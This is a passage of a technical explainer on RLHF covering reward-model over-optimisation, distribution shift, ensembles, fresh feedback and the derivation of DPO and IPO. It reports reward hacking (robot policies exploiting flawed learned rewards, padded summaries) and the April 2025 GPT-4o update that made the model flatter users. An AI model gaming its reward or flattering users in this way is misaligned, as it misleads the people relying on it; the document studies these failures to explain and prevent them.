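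They tested several explanations. Tripling the number of prompts on which the policy practised barely helped, so more samples alone were not the reason. The explanation that held up is that a good reward can be much simpler than a good policy. Their example is a maze. Judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but producing one requires knowing the right direction at every junction. A limited dataset may therefore be enough to learn the reward but too small to learn the policy directly. RL then searches only among policies that are best for some simple reward.

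If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as complicated as producing. Two experiments tested this. In the first, the summaries were only two words long, which left little to plan, and the second route gained at most about 1 percentage point. In the second, the reward measured word overlap with a particular human-written summary. A judge then has to know that summary, and a policy that knew it could copy it out. Here the second route brought no improvement.

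Both results support the explanation, but they come from small models on one type of task, judged mostly by an AI. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against its rivals. They note that similar arguments apply to demonstrations. If so, Christiano and Habryka could each be right about different tasks. Imitation should come close to RLHF when there are enough good demonstrations to settle nearly every choice the model has to make, or when producing an answer is hardly more complicated than judging it. It should fall further behind on long tasks with many decisions, where judging the work requires learning much less than doing it.

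## When do a reward model's scores go wrong, and what corrects them?

A reward model learns from people's comparisons of one policy's outputs, but RL then changes that policy. The reward model can predict people's choices well on outputs like those in its training data and still score the policy's later outputs wrongly. RL makes this worse because it moves the policy towards whatever scores highly, including outputs that score highly by mistake. Past some point, the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

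### The padded summary again

A reward model that credits length instead of key points gives the padded summary F a score of 2.08, the same as E, the best of the four, although F's true reward is 0. If the other scores are right and the reference policy is unchanged, the optimal policy changes as follows when the weight $\beta$ of the KL penalty falls.

| $\beta$ | Probability of F | Learned reward | True reward |
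|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 5% | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 15% | 1.28 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 27% | 1.69 | 1.13 |
| 0.25 | 42% | 1.97 | 1.09 |
| Towards 0 | 50% | 2.08 | 1.04 |

At first E and F mostly replace B, whose true reward is no higher than F's, so the average true reward rises. It peaks at about 1.14, near $\beta = 0.42$. Later it falls because E and F replace A, which is worth 1.39, while an equal mixture of E and F is worth only 1.04. The learned reward rises throughout, so a developer who watches only that number can't see the peak. If the learned reward for F were even slightly higher than for E, the policy would end up writing only F, and the true reward would fall to 0, below where it started.

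Testing the reward model before training the policy would give little warning, because if people judge random pairs of summaries from the reference policy, only 9.5% of the pairs compare F with another summary. When the pairs come from the policy trained at $\beta = 0.25$, 49% do. This change in the mix of outputs is called distribution shift.

### Why a small average error is not enough

Write $\hat r$ for the learned reward and $r$ for the true one. The amount by which the learned reward overstates a policy's quality is

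$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(y) - r(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,\big(\hat r(y) - r(y)\big)\right].$$

Fitting the reward model keeps its errors small on average over the reference policy's outputs, but optimisation multiplies each error's weight in the average by the ratio of the output's new probability to its old one. Output F's error of 2.08 contributes 0.10 to the average under the reference policy. As $\beta$ approaches zero, F becomes ten times as likely and its contribution grows to 1.04.

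The ratio can be far larger than ten. Suppose a response has a one-in-a-million probability and scores 20, while its true reward and all other scores are close to 0. The mistake adds 0.00002 to the average error, and a test set would almost never contain the response. Yet at $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy produces it 99.8% of the time. In practice, the policy may never sample this response during training, which offers some protection.

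Liu, Shi and Sun point out that good predictions under one distribution of responses do not guarantee good behaviour under another. More data of the same kind may not help. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show that even with unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's outputs, training finds the reward model that best fits those outputs, which is generally not the best one for a later policy's outputs. Their argument assumes that the reward model can't represent human judgment exactly. They also cite a 2025 paper by Fluri and colleagues, which shows that low training error does not guarantee low regret. Regret is how much less reward a policy earns than the best policy would.

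Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact formula for what optimising the wrong reward achieves. For the optimal policy, the gain in true reward is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(r,\; \frac{e^{\hat r/\beta}}{Z}\right),$$

the covariance, over the reference policy's outputs, between true reward and the factor by which optimisation multiplies each output's probability. At a high $\beta$ these factors vary little, and a reward model that is roughly right about common outputs is good enough. At a low $\beta$ the few highest-scoring outputs dominate, so the result depends on whether the reward model is right about those. Errors enter exponentially. Overrating F by 2.08 multiplies its weight by 8 at $\beta = 1$, by 64 at $\beta = 0.5$ and by 4,096 at $\beta = 0.25$.

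### Misleading correlations

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used simulated robots to study misleading correlations, like the one between length and key points. For each task, they added varying amounts of random action to an expert policy to produce better and worse behaviour, then used the task's true reward to label 52,326 pairs of behaviours. They trained a reward model on the pairs, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

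| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target with an arm | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching a patient's itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

On all three tasks, the learned reward scored the failing policy higher than the successful one, so RL had worked and a better optimiser would not have helped.

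For example, nearly all the feeding robot's recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front, so the distance between spoon and mouth predicted success about as well as the signed difference in their positions, which becomes negative once the spoon has passed the mouth. Because the reward model relied on the signed difference, the policy earned extra reward for moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast-moving arms had done slightly better in the training data, and the policy learned to fold the arm and spin it faster than in any training example.

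Accuracy on held-out comparisons predicted these failures poorly. When Tien and colleagues added realistic noise to the labels, some reward models had the same or better test accuracy, but the policies became much worse. A larger reward model was closer to the true reward on the training data but further from it on the states the trained policy visited. Removing irrelevant measurements, such as joint speeds, usually helped, but not in the feeding task, where the misleading measurement was relevant.

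These were small networks without pretraining, and larger datasets did fix the learned reward in a simple running task where the true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed. Pretrained language models have better features available, but they can still make the same kind of mistake. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

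### Measuring over-optimisation

Tracking true quality throughout training would take an enormous number of human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a large "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised against a proxy and measured the result with the gold model.

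They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

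with separate constants $a$ and $b$ for each method. The constant $a$ describes the early gain and $b$ how quickly the proxy's errors use it up. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the best stopping points. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back at zero at twice that distance. The RL curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and is back at zero about 2.7 times as far out. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it successfully up to $n = 60{,}000$.

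Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so they withstood more optimisation. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons improved the proxies a lot, but training on the same comparisons four times didn't help. A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its score peaked when the policy had moved about the same distance from its starting point.

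Random noise in the proxy can't explain the falling part of the curve. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Choosing outputs with high proxy scores then selects partly for noise, and the share of the proxy's gain that is real is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

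If the true reward and the reward model's error have equal variances, half of the gain in score is real. This error makes the true reward rise less than the score, but never makes it fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the observed fall in true reward mainly to outputs unlike the training data, where a pattern such as "longer is better" no longer holds.

### How far the data allows a policy to go

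Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models in their experiments, but later work has found similar behaviour elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the RL curve also fits methods such as DPO that train no separate reward model. Gao and colleagues could not find a simple law for the amount of comparison data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They imagine a large collection of possible responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes a fraction $p$ of these responses relevant. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no method can raise the average true reward by more than

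$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The second term comes from a counting argument. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses. We know nothing about the rest, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average, and a policy can do no better than to pick the top response that people have compared. The highest of $N$ draws from a normal distribution grows only like $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$.

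A developer should therefore let the policy move further as data accumulates, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Even if every response were relevant to every prompt, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise the ceiling by only 37%.

The theory assumes that rewards are independent, which leaves out the shared features that let a reward model score new responses. Its predictions still held in a version of Gao and colleagues' experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score reached, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. But $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so it is more certain that the score grows slowly with $M$ than that it follows the square root of the logarithm. Aouad and colleagues had no human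 labels, and they selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy instead of running RL.

### The KL penalty

A KL penalty limits how much more likely any output can become, and so how far optimisation can magnify an error, but it doesn't correct the scores. In the example, the policy's true reward is 1.14 with the best $\beta$, but could approach 2.08 with a correct reward model. Finding the best $\beta$ also requires some measure of true quality.

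In their RL experiments, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. Penalizing that movement made the policy stop moving sooner but did not raise the gold score at a given distance, so it had the same effect as ending training early. They warned that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

Staying close to the starting policy also prevents real improvements, and it protects less when the comparisons came from another model, as *Helping or Herding?* points out. A policy can exploit the penalty too. Tien and colleagues used another network to estimate how far robots had strayed from the reward model's training data, and penalised them for it. The policies learned to score well on this combined reward too, but performed worse than before.

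### Ensembles

Combining several reward models helps when they are wrong about different outputs. If one model in five counts words and the other four count key points, F's average score is 0.42 instead of 2.08, and its median score is 0. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if the models' errors average out to zero, the result of optimising against the ensemble approaches the result of optimising the true reward as more models are added.

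Each reward model in an ensemble can add a different constant to all the scores for a prompt, which makes the lowest or median score across the models meaningless unless the scores are adjusted first. *Helping or Herding?* solved this by adding a small penalty during reward-model training that keeps the scores in each pair centred on zero.

The experiments covered summaries, a chat assistant and factual consistency, with five reward models in each ensemble. Ensembles beat single reward models, and those with separately pretrained members beat those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Separate pretraining is expensive, but it produces diverse models. Two such models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 summaries was best. Disagreement grew during RL, especially with a weak KL penalty, so it could serve as a warning that the policy has moved too far.

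Some faults remained because every reward model in the ensemble shared them. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual consistency and too long when it was for overall quality, and the chat assistant overused formulaic answer formats. The reward models shared these faults because they had all learned from the same data. If the summary with more key points is also the longer one in every comparison, five reward models can all learn to reward length instead of key points.

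### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues try to get more out of the comparisons that a developer already has. As the policy changes, they retrain the reward model and give more weight to pairs that the current policy $\pi$ would be likely to produce:

$$w(y^+, y^-) = \frac{\pi(y^+)\,\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}.$$

At $\beta = 1$ in the summary example, a comparison of F with A would get a weight of 4.7, and a comparison of A with B would get 0.6. If the reward model can't fit every comparison, retraining then favors the pairs that matter now. The method needs no new labels. After each retraining, the current policy also becomes the new reference for the KL penalty, because the reward model should now be most accurate near that policy.

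With an 8-billion-parameter gold model as the judge, this raised the win rate of a small Pythia model's summaries against reference summaries from 62.9% under ordinary PPO to 73.6%. For a Qwen model, the rate rose from 80.5% to 89.6%. Gains on a chat task were smaller, about 3 to 4 points.

Much of the gain came from changing the reference. In a separate single run with Pythia, PPO scored 59.6%, PPO with only the new reference scored 67.5%, and the full method scored 71.7%. Weights of this kind vary widely, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, which must have left them nearly equal. A pair that had become a million times more probable would then count at most 1.4% more. The experiments are good evidence for retraining in stages, but weaker evidence for reweighting itself.

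Reweighting also can't supply missing information. If nobody has compared a spoon behind the patient's head with one in front, there is no comparison to give more weight to.

### Fresh comparisons

New judgments of the current policy's outputs do supply that information. If people compare F with A as soon as F becomes common, they will choose A, and retraining the reward model on those choices has to lower F's score. The 2017 system collected comparisons throughout training, often at first and less often over time, so that the reward model was useful early but could still adapt as the agent reached new situations.

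To test how much the timing of feedback mattered, Christiano and colleagues also trained agents with all the labels collected at the beginning. A program with access to the true reward supplied the labels, so they were accurate. On Pong, a simple tennis game, the agent still sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves over and over. Since the labels were accurate, the problem was when they had been collected. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people should give feedback during RL training instead of only beforehand.

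Gao and colleagues used their RL curve to estimate the benefit of fresh labels. If training covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the formula becomes

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b \log k),$$

which adds $b\,d\log k$. At the distance where a single round would peak, the gold score is $b\,d$, so splitting the same journey into two rounds raises it by $\log 2$, or 69%. This is a prediction and not a measurement. It assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that distances add up, and it must fail for large $k$, since otherwise the reward would grow without limit. Fresh labels also do nothing about the losses from random noise, which reduce $a$.

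Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining the reward model can reinforce its errors. The policy's outputs shape the next reward model's training data, but ordinary RL ignores this influence. A policy that exploits an error fills the new data with a narrow range of examples, and a reward model with too little capacity may fit them badly and keep the error. In their small simulations, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward, and a larger reward model often helped considerably.

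Gauthier and colleagues adjust a response's score by how much the latest retraining changed it. If retraining lowered the score, it was probably too high, so the policy gets less reward for that response. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, this version beat ordinary repeated RLHF in 54.6% of comparisons that had a winner, though 374 of the 817 comparisons were ties. A version with direct access to the simulated judge won 63.2%. The experiment trained only the last layer of its reward model, which limits the model's capacity and makes the problem more likely. It also compared the method only with ordinary retraining, so the results don't show that retraining is worse than keeping the old reward model.

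### Errors that the judges share

All four remedies bring the learned reward closer to people's judgments, or limit the damage when it differs from them. None helps if the judgments themselves are wrong, as when people approve of a wrong answer because it is persuasive. Reweighting repeats the old mistakes, every member of an ensemble learns them, and fresh comparisons add more. Gao and colleagues listed the absence of such mistakes as the main limitation of their experiments, where the gold model was correct by definition.

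A better-known example is the update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In its initial explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

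OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes RL training that combines several reward signals, covering matters such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users can also favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

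OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations, and the company published no experiment that separates the effects. The thumbs-up data therefore likely contributed, but it hasn't been shown to be the only cause. The flattery also isn't necessarily over-optimisation in Gao and colleagues' sense. A reward model that predicted users' reactions perfectly could still have encouraged flattery, because users liked it.

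The checks before release had the same weakness. OpenAI tried the model with a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their choices between responses and how they used it. The company's standard tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

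## Does RLHF need a particular training algorithm or a separate reward model?

Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari agents with A2C and their simulated robots with TRPO. They kept settings that already worked for ordinary RL, except that they adjusted TRPO's bonus for varied behaviour, because an agent that has stopped exploring adapts poorly when the learned reward changes. Language-model developers later settled on PPO, then tried simpler algorithms, and some stopped using RL. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the most, dropping both the RL stage and the separate reward model.

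### What an optimiser does with a score

The common RL algorithms for language models make a response more probable if it scores higher than expected and less probable if it scores lower. They differ in how they estimate the expected score and in how much one update can change the policy.

REINFORCE, the oldest of them, changes the policy's parameters in the direction

$$\big(r(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

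where the baseline $b$ is, for example, the average of recent rewards. The baseline doesn't change the direction of the update on average, but it makes the update much less noisy.

PPO usually adds a second network, the critic, which reads the prompt and the response so far and predicts the final reward. Each token (a word or piece of a word) therefore has its own baseline, and the difference between the outcome and the prediction is the token's advantage, $A$. PPO also uses each batch of responses for several updates, so it limits how far they can go. If $\omega$ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote it, PPO maximises

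$$\min\big(\omega A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\omega,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage by more than 20% does not improve the objective any further. This limit applies to each batch separately, whereas the KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy since training began.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the clipping but drops the critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the rest of the group:

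$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose the policy writes summary B twice, A once and E once, with the earlier rewards of 0, 0, 1.39 and 2.08. REINFORCE with the group's mean as its baseline weights the four samples by −0.87, −0.87, 0.52 and 1.21. GRPO divides these weights by the standard deviation of the rewards, 0.90, which gives −0.96, −0.96, 0.58 and 1.35. If the reward model doubled every score, GRPO's advantages would stay the same. The drawback is that a prompt whose responses barely differ in reward counts as much as one whose responses differ greatly, even if the small differences are only noise in the reward model.

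The choice of training algorithm doesn't affect what the reward means or where it comes from. The formula for the optimal policy depends on the reward, the reference policy and $\beta$, not on the algorithm that searches for it. But how close a real training run gets to that policy can depend on how the algorithm is tuned. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained a 34-billion-parameter code model with PPO, using test results as the reward. Before RL, the model solved 38.6% of introductory problems with five attempts at each. Basic PPO with small batches cut this to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference policy slowly follow the trained one raised it to 44.4%. A comparison of two algorithms can therefore reflect how well each was tuned.

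### Selection without reinforcement learning

Best-of-$n$ sampling, which Gao and colleagues used alongside PPO, needs no optimiser because it only keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ responses from the reference policy. If the reference policy writes E 5% of the time, E appears in the output with probability $1 - 0.95^n$, the chance that at least one of the $n$ samples is E.

| Policy | B or F | A | E | Mean reward |
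|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 65% | 30% | 5% | 0.52 |
| RL optimum at $\beta = 1$ | 29% | 53% | 18% | 1.11 |
| Best of 4 | 18% | 64% | 19% | 1.27 |
| Best of 16 | 0.1% | 44% | 56% | 1.77 |

Best-of-$n$ sampling requires the model to write $n$ responses for every one that a user sees. Moving far from the reference policy takes many more samples, because the KL divergence from it is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Going from 16 samples to 1,000 raises this limit only from 1.8 to 5.9. RL does its sampling during training instead. Developers can also fine-tune the model on the selected responses, which makes some of the improvement permanent.

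Best-of-$n$ is not RLHF under a definition that requires RL, such as the one Casper and colleagues use. But all four ideas still apply. People compare responses, a reward model extends their judgments to new responses, and selection produces better output than the imitating model does on average.

### Deriving DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the reward model by using the optimal-policy formula backwards. Solved for the reward, the formula gives the reward for which a policy $\pi$ would be the best:

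$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The normalising term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which is far too many to compute. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and subtraction removes it:

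$$r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}.$$

Putting this difference into the ordinary reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)} \right).$$

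The policy is now the only unknown. Training needs the two models' probabilities for the responses in the dataset, but no new responses and no scores.

We can check this with the summaries. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy multiplied A's probability by 1.78, from 30% to 53%, and B's by 0.44, from 60% to 27%. The first factor is four times the second, and $\log 4 = 1.39$, which is the difference between their rewards. The two policies are therefore enough to calculate how strongly people preferred A to B.

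The quantity $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is called the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues proved that it can represent any reward function up to a constant for each prompt, which comparisons cannot determine.

DPO weights each pair by $1-p$, as reward-model training does. A step moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,(1-p)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big],$$

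where $p$ is the probability that the implicit rewards give to the person's actual choice. Training normally starts at the reference policy, where every implicit reward is zero and $p$ is 0.5 for every pair. When Rafailov and colleagues left out the weight $1-p$, the model could degenerate. With it, and with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and did at least as well in summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

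### Preferences that look certain

When one response wins every comparison with another, a larger gap between their rewards always lowers the Bradley-Terry loss. In DPO that gap depends on a ratio of probabilities, so the policy can keep lowering the loss by making the losing response less and less likely. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out that the KL penalty can't prevent this, however large $\beta$ is. The problem can arise even when the true preference is only 80%, because a dataset with one judgment per pair records every preference as 100%.

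In theory, a separate reward model has the same infinite optimum. In practice, developers regularise it or stop its training early, so its scores stay finite and the KL penalty still has some effect. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this imperfect fit protects ordinary RLHF and that DPO lacks this protection.

Their remedy starts from a general objective. Let $q$ be the probability that people prefer the policy's response to one from the distribution that produced the dataset, and let $\Psi$ be any function that never decreases. The policy maximises the average of $\Psi(q)$ minus a KL penalty with weight $\tau$. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds, $\log(q/(1-q))$, and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the solution is the same as for RLHF and DPO. But the log-odds rise steeply as $q$ approaches 1. Raising $q$ from 99% to 99.9% increases them more than five times as much as raising it from 50%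 to 60%.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses $\Psi(q) = q$ instead. Let $h$ be the DPO difference without the factor $\beta$:

$$h = \log \frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}.$$

The method uses each comparison in both orders, with a target of $1/\tau$ for the winner against the loser and 0 for the loser against the winner. The two squared errors add up to

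$$\Big(h - \frac{1}{\tau}\Big)^2 + (-h)^2 = 2\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2 + \text{constant},$$

so training moves $h$ towards $1/(2\tau)$ and stops there. At $\tau = 0.5$ the target is 1, which means that the odds of writing the winner and not the loser become 2.7 times what they were. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on small artificial problems, where it avoided DPO's overfitting.

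A fixed target can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy can reach zero IPO loss and still give the losing response more probability if the reference policy favoured the loser strongly enough. The reference policy for the summaries generates B twelve times as often as E, so multiplying E's relative odds by 2.7 still leaves B more than four times as likely.

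In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use such cases to support a wider objection, arguing that the two methods are equivalent only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives every preferred response more probability than the rejected one. Otherwise, they say, DPO rewards improvement over the reference policy without ensuring that the trained policy makes the preferred response more likely than the rejected one. They add a constraint to correct this and report better benchmark results.

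Yang and colleagues' condition fails in the example. At $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy produces E 18% of the time and B 27%, although people prefer E. But this policy is the RLHF solution, and DPO with unlimited data would reach it too. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' proof that the two optima coincide under Bradley-Terry doesn't need the condition, which is better read as a warning about the KL penalty that both methods share. Yang and colleagues' argument about the training process is stronger. DPO's weight $1-p$ shrinks from 0.5 to 0.08 by the time E overtakes B, so training can slow down before the policy ranks the two correctly.

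### What offline DPO leaves out

DPO keeps the first two ideas: people still judge outputs instead of producing them, and they judge by comparing. Some variants, such as KTO, use a different kind of judgment. DPO also has a reward, but in its original, offline form it trains on a fixed set of pairs and never uses that reward to score new responses.

In ordinary RLHF, the reward model has to score accurately whatever the policy writes during training. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues list the assumption that it can as one of two risky approximations in RLHF, and credit DPO with avoiding it. The other, which DPO keeps, is that scores can stand in for comparisons. Xu and colleagues reply that DPO has the first problem in another form, because changing the policy on the recorded responses also changes it on all the others, and offline training includes no check of that effect.

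The probabilities of all responses must add up to 1, but the DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of responses in the dataset. Xu and colleagues give an example with three responses. The reference policy generates each of the first two half the time and never generates the third, and the only comparison in the dataset favours the first over the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum when the second response has probability zero, regardless of how the policy divides the remaining probability between the other two. A policy that generates the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore minimizes the loss. PPO with a KL penalty on the policy's own outputs could not produce the third response.

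The example depends on a reference probability of exactly zero, which language models hardly ever give. But Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, show that the problem is more general. Suppose a method's learned reward has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the reference policy's responses. They bound how far the resulting policy falls short of the optimum by a multiple of

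$$C\sqrt{\varepsilon}, \qquad C = \max_{\pi,\,x,\,y} \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

$C$ is the largest factor by which any policy under consideration could magnify an error. For online RLHF, we only need to consider policies near the reference policy, because a KL penalty on fresh samples keeps the trained policy within a distance of $2R/\beta$ of the reference, where $R$ is the largest magnitude of a learned reward. For DPO, the maximum has to cover every policy, so a single response with a reference probability of one in a billion makes $C$ at least a billion. These are worst-case guarantees, so they don't show what usually happens.

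An unjudged response can also gain probability for good reasons. In another of Song and colleagues' examples, a response's logit, the number that determines its probability, depends on two features. The three responses have features $(1, 0)$, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the reference policy writes each a third of the time. If people prefer the second response to the first, training shifts weight from the first feature to the second. Once the first weight has fallen by 1 and the second has risen by 1, the probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67%. The preferred response has become less likely, and the probability of the unjudged one has doubled. That unjudged response is a summary like E if the second feature is the number of key points, or like F if it is length.

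### Does training on fresh outputs matter?

In this debate, "online" means the policy trains on responses it has just generated. The labels usually come from a model fitted to the old comparisons, so online training may use no more human information than offline training.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline training using the same IPO loss. An 11-billion-parameter model replaced human judges and labelled four datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. The offline policies trained directly on these labels. The online policies trained on their own responses, judged by a smaller preference model that had been trained on the same labels. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally won more comparisons, and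 their best result was higher on all four datasets. The gap is more convincing because the researchers tried many settings for offline training and only one for online.

They then tested several explanations.

- *Wider coverage.* They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained offline on them. Although the data were the same, performance barely improved on three of the four datasets. On the Chatbot Arena data it came close to online training.
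- *Better responses.* They made a new offline dataset from the strong final policies of the online runs. Training on it improved the starting model only slightly.
- *More accurate judgment.* As classifiers, the offline policies chose the preferred response in 60% to 70% of pairs, while the online ones stayed around 50% or below. Yet the online policies wrote better responses.
- *Larger models.* The gap remained when they scaled up the policy.

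The most informative result is that a little shuffling did no harm but complete shuffling did. A comparison therefore seems to help most when the policy is currently likely to write the responses being compared, and it can be nearly useless earlier or later in training. Offline training also improved when the pairs came from a model close to the starting policy. Tang and colleagues used models with 770 million parameters for most of this work and did not test the strongest models of the time.

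The first test does not necessarily contradict Song and colleagues, who blame poor coverage, because the shuffled data covered only what one online run had produced, not everything an offline policy might drift towards.

Song and colleagues also tested how much a proper KL penalty can achieve by itself. Their method, HyPO, trains on the usual DPO pairs but also has the policy write fresh, unscored responses to measure its distance from the reference policy. On summaries by a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. PPO still did better in earlier work with the same set-up. Some of the benefit of fresh responses thus comes from measuring how far the policy has moved from the reference, and scoring them appears to add more.

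### Explicit and implicit rewards

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked how well DPO's implicit reward scores new responses. They trained pairs of reward models from the same language model, using the same comparisons and loss. In each pair, the explicit model computed its reward with a scalar head, while the implicit model used $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as its reward.

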